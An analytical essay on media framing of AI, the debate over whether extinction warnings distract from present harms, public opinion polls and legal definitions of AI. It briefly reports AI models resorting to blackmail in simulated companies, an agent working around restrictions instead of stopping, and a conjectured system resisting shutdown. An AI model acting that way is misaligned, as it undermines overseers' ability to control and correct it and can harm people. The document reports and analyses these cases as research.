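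Researchers do not seem to have published a figure for how often a single article discusses both present harms and human extinction. Their methods tend to separate the two. Roe and Perkins assigned each headline a single theme. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites a study that divides AI news into four narratives: existential risk, immediate societal risks, balanced risks, and "effective accelerationism", which favours developing AI as fast as possible. An article that moves from fake images to extinction might count as "balanced", but so might one that weighs job losses against medical advances.

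*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) reports what share of each country's AI articles covered each category in a list of AI risks drawn up at MIT. The shares differed between countries in every category except privacy and security. If each article could count in several categories, the same data could show which risks appear together.

A single news article can use "AI" for very different technologies. In May 2023 *The New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI (Metz, 2023, *The Godfather of A.I. Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*). Hinton's immediate concern was a flood of false information online, but the article also covered the threat to jobs and, eventually, to humanity. It uses "A.I." for the source of all these dangers, although existing image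 and text generators could cause the first, while the last would need a far more capable machine. The article does list the dangers in the order they might arise, which many headlines have no room to do.

Coverage of present harms can be alarmist without mentioning extinction. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* examined 71 articles published between September 2025 and January 2026 about people who suffered psychiatric harm after using chatbots. Its researchers judged 29 headlines alarmist and 16 neutral. The articles described only 36 cases, so a reader who judged by the number of articles would think the harm about twice as common as the reported cases suggest. Many articles also gave no clear details of a crisis helpline, an omission that matters more to a vulnerable reader than the tone.

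### Robots and human verbs

Headline writers often call chatbots robots. One headline in the Columbia Journalism Review's collection called ChatGPT "the scarily intelligent robot", and a *Telegraph* headline about men who would use it to write Valentine's messages called it an "AI robot". Critics also object to pictures of humanoid machines beside stories about software. The content analyses described here examined text, so we can't tell from them how common such pictures are. Few Americans told Pew that they thought of robots first, so the pictures haven't made most people think of robots instead of chatbots.

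Critics also object to anthropomorphic language, which attributes human abilities to machines. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, give the example "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France". The verb "says" can encourage readers to imagine a speaker who means something. *AnthroScore* (2024), which measures how far a sentence treats an AI system as a person, found more of this language in news headlines than in research abstracts. Verbs typical of the most anthropomorphic headlines included "say", "hire", "beat" and "fool".

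Nguyen and Wischnewski found that 45.5% of the articles about LLMs presented the technology as something that acts, but only 8.8% (0.8% of all the AI articles in their collection) attributed thought or knowledge to it. None attributed feelings to an LLM. Use of human terms varied between outlets but not between regions. These terms weren't always flattering, as some journalists called chatbots "bullshitters". But only about 6% of the sentences with an LLM as their subject denied that it could do something.

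Counting single words can overstate how often news reports anthropomorphise AI. SciTechDaily reports on a 2025 study by Aune, Baker and colleagues of the mental verbs that news writers use with "AI" and "ChatGPT". "Needs" appeared with "AI" 661 times, while "knows" appeared with "ChatGPT" 32 times. But "AI needs electricity" is no more anthropomorphic than "the car needs petrol". Defining anthropomorphism too broadly can also inflate the count. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* analyses *The Washington Post*'s story about Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who came to believe that the company's LaMDA chatbot was conscious. It counts the phrase "artificially intelligent chatbot generator" as explicitly anthropomorphic, and by that standard nearly every article about AI would qualify.

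Journalists can also exaggerate what a system does without using verbs normally reserved for people. In *The AI doctor will see you now*, Bunz and Braghieri (2022) examined 365 articles from 1980 to 2019 about AI that does the work of doctors or nurses. They found that the articles tended to present the AI as better than the human experts.

### Giving the same system another name

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, ran two experiments on the names for software that makes decisions or helps people make them. They recruited participants online, mostly in Britain, and published the results before ChatGPT was released.

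In the first experiment, 397 people each received one of ten names, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model", with no description of the system. They rated statements such as "artificial intelligence is complex" on a five-point scale. The name explained 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed and 36% of the variation in how easily people could picture it. It explained less of the variation in how capable the system seemed (18%), how human-like and how controllable it seemed (14% each), and how complex it seemed (11%).

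Participants thought "artificial intelligence" was more capable than an "algorithm" or an "automated system", more human-like than most of the other names, and less controllable than a "computer program" or a "robot". These effects are large for a change in wording, but the largest are unsurprising. Nearly everyone has used a computer and few have encountered a sophisticated statistical model, so the answers partly show that participants knew what the words mean.

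The name made no clear difference when the same people judged whether the system would do 13 tasks better or worse than a human. On a five-point scale, the average for every name was within 0.14 points of the average for "artificial intelligence". The task mattered far more, with ratings for predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness differing by about 1.8 points. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with a human led people to treat every name as meaning "not a human".

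In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story about a worker named Chris. In one version, he was told which machine part to check in a factory, and in the other, his performance was evaluated from recordings of his calls with customers. The decision was made by either a human manager or a system, which was given one of six names. Participants rated fairness and trust from 1 to 7 with one question each, and answered seven more questions about whether the procedure was just.

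| Average rating, from the lowest-rated name to the highest | Assigning a machine part | Evaluating phone calls |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 5.56 to 5.91 | 3.00 to 4.05 |
| Trust | 4.60 to 5.28 | 2.48 to 3.67 |

Overall, people thought the decision was fairer when it came from an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than from "artificial intelligence". They also trusted the "algorithm", the "sophisticated statistical model" and the "robot" more than "artificial intelligence". The name had no clear effect on people's answers about whether the procedure was just.

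The names mattered most when the system evaluated a person, where the gap between the lowest and highest ratings was more than a point. Each of the 14 groups had only about 44 people. If answers within a group typically spread by 1.5 points, chance alone would separate the highest and lowest of six groups by a little over half a point. The differences for the phone-call task are probably real, but those for the machine-part task could be mostly noise. The task still affected ratings more than the name did, since even the fairest-sounding system for evaluating calls scored 1.5 points below the least fair-sounding one for assigning parts.

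"Sophisticated statistical model" got the highest ratings for evaluating calls but the lowest for assigning parts, so a company can't make every system sound fair by choosing one label. "AI" sounded more capable than "algorithm" in the first experiment, but people trusted it less in the second. People who warn the public about "AI" may benefit from both reactions, while people who sell it have to deal with the distrust.

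The choice of name can also change what researchers conclude. An earlier study by Lee found no clear difference in trust between an algorithm and a human manager who assigned work. Langer and colleagues got the same result with "computer program" and "robot", but with the other four names, including Lee's "algorithm", people trusted the manager more. Two teams could therefore easily report conflicting findings about the same system if they used different names for it. This doesn't prove that the names differ in their effect, because two results on either side of the threshold for statistical significance can be very close.

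### Human verbs and a "Doomsday" packet

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) varied the language around the system and kept its name the same or nearly the same. Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited Americans with no background in computing, 815 of whom passed a reading test. Each participant read seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles, either about LLMs or about recommendation systems, which suggest films and products.

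For each topic, one group read a version with human-like language and another read a plainer version with the same content. The human-like version of one LLM article included the statement that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The plainer one referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group, of 97 people, read a packet the researchers called "Doomsday", which contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, the *New York Times* article about Hinton, and an Anthropic report in which AI models resorted to blackmail in simulated companies.

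Participants answered questions before and after reading. The table shows how much the average answer changed on three of the 13 measures, each on a five-point scale.

| What people read | AI is good for society | Testing makes AI safe | Humans may lose control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs, human-like language | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| LLMs, plain language | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like language | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
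| Recommendation systems, plain language | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
| "Doomsday" packet | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

Human-like language made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors to compare how well the results fit two hypotheses, that the wording has an effect and that it has none. A factor above 3 counts as moderate evidence for one hypothesis over the other. When they combined the two topics, 12 of the 13 measures favoured no effect, with factors between 3.8 and 9.2. The thirteenth, on whether AI would match human teachers, was inconclusive.

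The study is good evidence against large effects and weaker evidence against small ones. The researchers had to assume a size for any real effect, and when they halved it, the number of LLM measures that favoured no effect fell from seven to two. Their result agrees with an earlier experiment by Inie and colleagues, in which anthropomorphic descriptions did not change trust in AI products overall.

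The "Doomsday" packet made people think AI was less good for society, and the evidence for this change was overwhelming (a Bayes factor of about 147,000). The four groups that read neutral explanations became slightly more positive, by 0.10 points on average, so the effects of the warning and the explanations differed by about half a point. The packet also reduced confidence in safety testing, but it did not change how likely people thought AI was to replace human workers.

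The falls in the last column, which appear even among people who read about catastrophe, are weak evidence that people became less afraid of losing control of AI. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control and safety testing afterwards, and the later statements about control were harder to agree with. One was that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. The differences between groups are still informative. Agreement fell by about 0.2 points less in the "Doomsday" group than in the two LLM groups, and by nearly 0.6 less than among those who had read about recommendation systems.

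Hou and colleagues did not test those gaps, but the contrast between the topics matters for polls about "AI". People who had just read neutral explanations of LLMs were about 0.4 points more worried about losing control of "AI" than those who had read about film recommendations, a difference more than three times the largest effect of human-like language on the same question. This supports the suspicion that answers about "AI" depend on which system people have in mind. The pattern may have a narrower explanation, because the LLM articles said that nobody knows exactly how the models work, and one of the later questions was about AI that nobody fully understands.

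Hou and colleagues report that the "Doomsday" group also described a chatbot in more human-like terms afterwards. They call the evidence strong, but their reported Bayes factor is 2.67, below their own threshold of 3, so either the figure is a misprint or the finding is uncertain.

The packet tested whether reading can change opinions at all. It combined material on future catastrophe, false information online and laboratory experiments, so its effect is hard to attribute to any one message. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected. The packet can't show whether warnings of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms, which Hoes and Gilardi tested with separate headlines.

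Langer's and Hou's results are compatible. In Langer's experiments, the name was nearly all that people knew about the system, while Hou's participants had several pages of explanation. Langer and colleagues suspected that such detail would weaken the effect of a name, but did not test this. If they are right, wording should matter most where readers have the least information, in headlines, push notifications and poll questions.

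### The label "AI-generated"

The word "AI" also affects opinion when publishers use it to label news. Altay and Gilardi (2024) labelled some headlines as AI-generated in two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made people rate a headline as less accurate and less willing to share it, whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

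The distrust arose because readers assumed the label meant that an AI had written the whole headline without human supervision. A journalist who uses a chatbot to shorten a headline and a website that publishes thousands of unchecked articles could both use the words "AI-generated", so the website's reputation makes readers distrust the honest journalist too. Publishers can avoid this by describing what the AI did, for example "a reporter wrote this article and used AI to translate it".

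Readers don't always assume full automation, though. *Readers struggle to understand AI's role in news writing, study suggests* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which people read articles whose bylines credited AI in different ways. Their interpretations varied widely and were often wrong, but most did not think the AI had acted independently. The wording may explain the difference, since "written with AI" implies a human partner and "AI-generated" doesn't.

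The label also adds to existing suspicion. Nielsen, who studies news audiences, summarises two years of surveys as showing that people expect news made with AI to be less trustworthy and cheaper to produce. Many also believe that news organisations already use AI often or always. These readers may not think an unlabelled article is any more likely to have been written by a person.

### One reading and years of coverage

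All these experiments measured people's opinions within minutes of reading. Hou's participants read excerpts from three articles, while someone who reads one article about AI a week reads more than 50 in a year. Suppose, as an invented example, that each article full of verbs normally used for people moves a reader's opinion by 0.02 points on a five-point scale. That effect would be too small to detect in an experiment with 815 people. Over a year, it would add up to about one point if none of it faded, but to almost nothing if it faded within days.

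*Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* cites a review of studies that followed people over time, which found that the effects of how news presents an issue persist beyond the first exposure. That review covered news in general and did not establish that small effects from many articles add up. They would also have few chances to add up here, since by Nguyen and Wischnewski's figures, a reader of typical AI news would have met an LLM that "thinks" or "knows" in fewer than one article in a hundred.

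Comparing years of coverage with years of polling would not show whether wording changes opinion either. Roe and Perkins suggest that alarming headlines may have taught the public to see AI as a threat, but they did not measure opinion. Millions of people tried ChatGPT in the same months that journalists began to write far more about AI and its dangers, and some of them will have formed their opinions from using it. Editors also choose stories that match what readers already fear, so coverage and worry could rise together even if the coverage persuaded nobody.

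## Does talk of catastrophe draw concern away from present harms?

Journalists often put fraud, job losses and human extinction into one story about "AI". Critics fear that talk of AI catastrophe lowers concern about present harms, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis. Experiments on readers give it little support. But its supporters worry at least as much about what lawmakers, funders and companies do, and the evidence on that is much weaker.

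### The case for the hypothesis

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The following month, the Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* objected that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to develop AI, which brings companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate and leaves other communities out.

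Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, make the argument more forcefully in the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Their list of real harms includes wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. They accuse AI companies of directing regulators towards imaginary dangers and backing the warnings with research that outsiders can't check. They also complain that "AI" is an ambiguous term, used in marketing as "magic fairy dust".

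Part of their case looks weaker now. They compared LLMs to enormous Magic 8 Balls that cannot reason, and called machines that escape control a fantasy. AI systems have since performed well enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the distraction argument could hold even if AI is powerful, because companies could use a real danger to change the subject just as easily as an imaginary one.

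Campaigners still argue that talk of catastrophe draws concern away from present harms. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, says AI companies shift attention to harms that haven't happened yet, whereas tobacco companies defended themselves by asking for more evidence of harm. He notes that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, praised the companies' voluntary rules seconds later, and within months was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act. This sequence fits the hypothesis, but ordinary lobbying against an expensive law could also explain it, and he offers no evidence that the warning caused the change.

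The argument is strongest when applied to decision-makers. A parliament has a limited number of sitting days, a foundation has a budget, and an editor has one front page. If extinction takes up more of these, other issues get less. Companies also have an obvious reason to prefer discussing future systems to paying for damage done by their current products. Decision-makers could give present harms less attention even if the public cared about them as much as before.

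### Replies from philosophers

*Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), a reply to the Nature editorial by the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price, argues that the more disastrous a possible failure, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the real chance was about 1 in 100. Commercial airliners have roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price thinks a danger to the whole species should have to be even less likely before we ignore it. By this standard, the editors would have needed to be almost certain that the warnings were wrong before dismissing them as "fearmongering".

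One objection is that a terrible enough imaginary disaster would then justify any precaution. Price accepts this as a general problem but replies that the probabilities people give for AI disaster are far from tiny.

His rule is a good reason to take catastrophic risk seriously, but it doesn't refute the distraction hypothesis, because a danger can deserve attention and still draw it away from something else. Price responds to that hypothesis separately and more briefly, asking why people shouldn't care about both present harms and catastrophe. He adds that governments will have to regulate both and that today's decisions will limit later ones. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 *TIME* article, Brauner and Chan similarly argued that fixing current problems could help prevent extinction.

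*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the critics' argument as a claim that extinction talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy, lets companies frame the debate around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, after 2022, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives also dominate policy debates in other industries, where they usually downplay risks.

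Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported". One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, though readers can check the paper's reasoning themselves. The paper mainly shows that critics haven't proved their case, so distraction may still happen. The researchers accept that some trade-offs may exist. For example, removing biased text from training data could reduce present harms without making extinction any less likely, so a company with limited staff would have to choose which problem to work on.

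### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the hypothesis on 10,800 readers recruited through the online platform Prolific. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three experiments, with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data so that they couldn't pick convenient ones afterwards.

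Three groups of participants each read five headlines, with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its present harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits. For "capability", they rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each problem. For "likelihood", they judged whether it would happen within ten years, and for "impact", how significant it would be if it did. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted P-value is roughly the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, after allowing for the number of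 tests. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause catastrophe | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause catastrophe | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause present harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
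| Capability to cause present harms | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause present harms | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read the catastrophe headlines thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Their ratings of six of the seven present harms also rose, although only one of those increases was clear after the adjustment. If the headlines had distracted readers from present harms, these ratings should have fallen.

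The fall of 0.42 in May is the best evidence for distraction in these experiments. Its adjusted P-value of 0.051 only just misses the usual threshold and deserves nearly the same weight as 0.049. But the fall did not reappear in June, when the sample was larger and participants rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. Judging by the June P-value, chance could have hidden a fall of up to about 0.2 points, but probably not one of 0.4. The effect may instead be confined to Britain, since half of the May participants were British and none of the June participants were. The experiment would be worth repeating with British readers.

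Whatever they read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they were picturing human extinction. Some may have given both a high score because the scale stopped at 10.

People can also avoid a trade-off in these ratings by scoring both dangers higher, whereas a voter with one vote or a donor with $50 has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank risks in the first two experiments, but they used the ratings to test the hypothesis in their published article. They also noticed that the "capability" question mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so they added the other two questions.

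Like the experiments on wording, these tested the effect of a single reading, and their participants were paid and took part online in 2024. No group read about catastrophe and present harms together, as readers of the *New York Times* article about Hinton did.

### An hour at Harvard

People at a public talk on AI catastrophe hear much more about it than people who read five headlines. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed counterarguments with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, for 35 minutes, and took questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.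 Of about 180 people, 89 completed both surveys.

Participants estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that nobody outside the companies does much to stop them. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change, because participants chose from seven bands and the median moved up by one. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 participants gave the same answer both times.

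| How much people already knew about the argument | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the argument. Newcomers' answers shifted most, while only two of the ten self-described experts changed theirs, so the apparent fall among experts could easily be chance. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a similar result from another survey, in which AI experts became only slightly more concerned after reading short texts on AI safety. That change was too small to distinguish from noise.

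The Harvard audience was unusual. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll that used the same wording. People who spend an evening at a talk with that title have probably thought about the subject or are worried already. The survey was anonymous, but some people may still have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. The speaker is also one of the paper's two authors.

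The survey had no questions about fraud, bias or any other present harm, so it can't test the distraction hypothesis. The organisers of a similar talk could test it by adding one such question.

### What people worry about most

Polls taken after three years of talk about catastrophe don't show it near the top of the public's worries. It should be there if such talk had crowded out other fears.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison of expert and public views, surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters about 18 scenarios, ranging from loss of privacy to the collapse of civilisation. Both groups thought existential risks were much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more damaging. Voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than experts did. The experts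 may not have been typical, since only 120 of the 8,000 the researchers emailed took part.

Anthropic (2026) commissioned a much larger poll, in which YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. Given a list of 20 possible harms, 64% were at least somewhat worried about job losses, 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves, and 52% about misinformation. More people worried about criminals, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue". Anthropic sells AI and has an interest in the results, but other surveys rank the harms similarly. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), which compares the public with people who work on AI, also lists inaccurate information among the most pressing concerns.

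Some rankings measure fear of catastrophe badly. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. surveyed 403 Americans in October 2025 about 16 concerns. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, and "ceding of more and more control to AIs" ranked seventh. But the survey described that concern using software that chooses advertisements and recommends videos, so a participant who was terrified of a machine takeover might reasonably have given it a low score. The scores from fourth to fifteenth place were also close together, so the seventh-place ranking means little.

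Job loss, the most common fear in Anthropic's poll, doesn't fit neatly into either present harms or future catastrophe. Some workers may already have lost jobs to AI, but most of the worry is about what employers will do next. According to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*, the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in Pew's latest poll. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that general concern has also risen.

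So worry about an everyday harm grew during years when warnings of extinction were common. That counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which the public has a fixed amount of worry. The warnings may still have had an effect, because AI also became better at office work, and people might have worried even more about their jobs without the warnings.

### Editors, funders and legislatures

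The evidence on institutions is mostly examples. Those collected by Swoboda and colleagues suggest that American politicians didn't forget present harms. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, issued a few months after the 2023 warnings, covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

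The British government's AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, is a better example for those who think talk of catastrophe draws concern away from present harms. Three of its four discussions of risk covered subjects linked to catastrophe, and the fourth covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally concentrates on global dangers, just as a climate summit spends little time on air pollution in one city. That is fair, though diplomats could also have discussed fraud, which often crosses borders.

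Funders didn't stop supporting work on present harms either, at least at first. The Ford Foundation gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works, $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. But foundations take months to approve grants, so a loss of interest in 2023 might not have shown up until later.

Roe and Perkins found far more warnings than reports of failures in British headlines, which suggests that talk of catastrophe may have drawn editors' attention away from present harms. But they didn't count headlines from before the alarm began, so their figures can't show whether coverage of present harms fell.

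Even good counts would be hard to interpret. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles about AI in one year, 40 of them about present harms, and 300 the next year, 60 of them about present harms. The 50% rise in articles about present harms could be cited against the hypothesis that warnings of extinction displace such coverage, while the fall in their share from 40% to 20% could be cited for it. Testing the hypothesis requires knowing how many articles about present harms the paper would have published in the second year without the warnings. If it would have published 90, the warnings reduced coverage by 30 articles, but if it would have published 45, they increased it by 15.

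The same difficulty applies to bills and grants. A researcher would need to compare places or periods that were alike except for the amount of catastrophe talk. These are hard to find because the 2023 warnings reached nearly every English-speaking country at about the same time.

### The reverse complaint

Some people who work on catastrophic risk have the opposite worry, that attention to present harms draws concern away from larger ones. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes their fear that working only on the harms of current algorithms may be like rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. Newsom's decisions in 2024 are an uncertain example. He signed the deepfake bills and vetoed the catastrophe bill partly because it ignored smaller, specialised systems, but he also said the bill could burden California's AI companies, and that may have mattered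 more.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on the reverse effect, whether talk of present harms draws concern away from catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi have suitable data, because one of their groups read only about present harms and then rated catastrophic risks. Their article gives estimates only for the catastrophe headlines, but the data are public, so another researcher could estimate the reverse effect without a new survey.

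### Do the two kinds of danger still separate?

The distraction hypothesis assumes that present harms and catastrophic risk are different subjects. In 2024 the public seemed to agree. Using factor analysis, which finds groups of answers that rise and fall together, Hoes and Gilardi found that ratings of catastrophic risks formed one group and ratings of present harms another. This may be partly because the researchers wrote each statement that people rated to represent one kind of danger or the other.

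Gruetzemacher and colleagues included more dangers that lie between present harms and catastrophe, such as cyberattacks and financial meltdown, and their results were less clear-cut. Voters who thought deliberate misuse of AI was likely also tended to think international conflict was likely. Those who thought conflict likely tended to think the same of catastrophe, and those who thought catastrophe likely tended to think the same of financial meltdown. Experts treated these dangers as more independent. Many voters may therefore see an AI disaster as the end of a chain of more ordinary troubles.

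The usual labels for AI risks are misleading. Bristow and colleagues point out that "near-term" harms such as bias will continue for the foreseeable future, while "long-term" problems of control could do serious damage within a decade. Using "safety" only for extinction risks also implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety problem for the people it affects.

Experts now give some familiar harms a substantial chance of becoming catastrophic. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information. Even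 with sensible safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%. Two of them, dangerous capabilities and the combined category of weapons and cyberattacks, are the usual subjects of catastrophe warnings. The other three were environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

Part of the confusion comes from differing definitions of "catastrophic". In the Delphi study, an event was catastrophic if it caused more than $100 billion in losses, more than a million deaths, or damage to civilisation that is hard to count, such as the collapse of democracy. A wave of fraud could qualify without killing anybody, since $100 billion is about a third of 1% of annual US economic output. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at around 800 million deaths produced probability estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. A journalist who reported both results as "the chance of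 an AI catastrophe" would be treating two very different events as the same.

Still, the study identifies a real possibility, which the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has described more carefully. Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive existential risk, in which an advanced AI causes a sudden disaster such as a takeover, from accumulative existential risk, in which smaller harms build up and interact. Manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken a society until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from.

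If accumulative risk is real, the distraction argument is weaker, because a regulator who fights disinformation is also helping to prevent catastrophe. One drawback of the idea is that almost any harm can be described as a step towards collapse, and nobody knows how many steps it would take. Present harms also deserve a response even without a link to catastrophe. Fake sexual images, for example, do serious harm but will probably never contribute to the fall of civilisation.

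Events in 2026 blurred the boundary further. According to the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* (2026), Anthropic did not release its model Claude Mythos to the general public because the model was far better than human experts at finding software flaws. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. The table applies Kasirzadeh's distinction to these cases and two older ones, and the routes to catastrophe it lists are conjectures.

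| Danger | What has already happened | How it might become catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Fake sexual images | Many people have become victims | No clear route |
| False information | AI makes it cheap to produce | Accumulative: people gradually stop trusting news, doctors and elections |
| AI that finds software flaws | A model outdoes human experts | Decisive if one attack disables essential services everywhere; accumulative if many attacks wear them down |
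| Agents that act without permission | Unintended actions on websites | Decisive: a far more capable system resists people who try to stop it |

The last two rows are the hardest to reconcile with the distraction hypothesis. The ability or behaviour already exists, though the catastrophe does not, so a warning about it is also about present systems. Bender disagrees, at least about the companies' warnings. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she calls them part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" that draws attention from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. She may be right that the warnings are good for business, but a company can profit from a true warning, and knowing its motive doesn't help a hospital decide whether to repair its software.

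## How do laws decide what counts as AI?

Public worry about AI creates legal duties only when a law identifies who has to act, and that often depends on how the law defines AI. Suppose a state requires every lender that uses AI to check its system for bias. A bank that scores applicants with a statistical formula from the 1990s must run the check if the definition covers statistics, but not if it covers only machine learning, even though the people the bank refuses face much the same risk either way.

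In *Defining Technologies of Our Time*, a US-focused handbook for legislators published by the policy group Aspen Digital, Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026) trace almost every definition of AI in current and proposed law to four families. They argue that exact wording has mattered more since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that judges no longer have to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. They go too far in suggesting that Congress can no longer leave definitions to agencies, since it can still do so explicitly. But an agency that stretches a vague definition to cover a new product is now more likely to lose in court.

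### Four families of definition

Congress first defined AI in the defence budget law of 2018, the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act. The definition has five alternatives, and a system that fits any of them counts as AI. They include systems that learn from data, systems designed to "think or act like a human", and techniques designed to "approximate a cognitive task". The Pentagon wanted to coordinate research and spending across its branches, and a broad definition does little harm for that purpose. It would be close to useless as a rule for companies, because simple statistics and hand-written rules can approximate a cognitive task too. Mark Dalton adds in his handbook entry on the act that the breadth invites "AI washing", in which suppliers label ordinary software as AI to win money or prestige.

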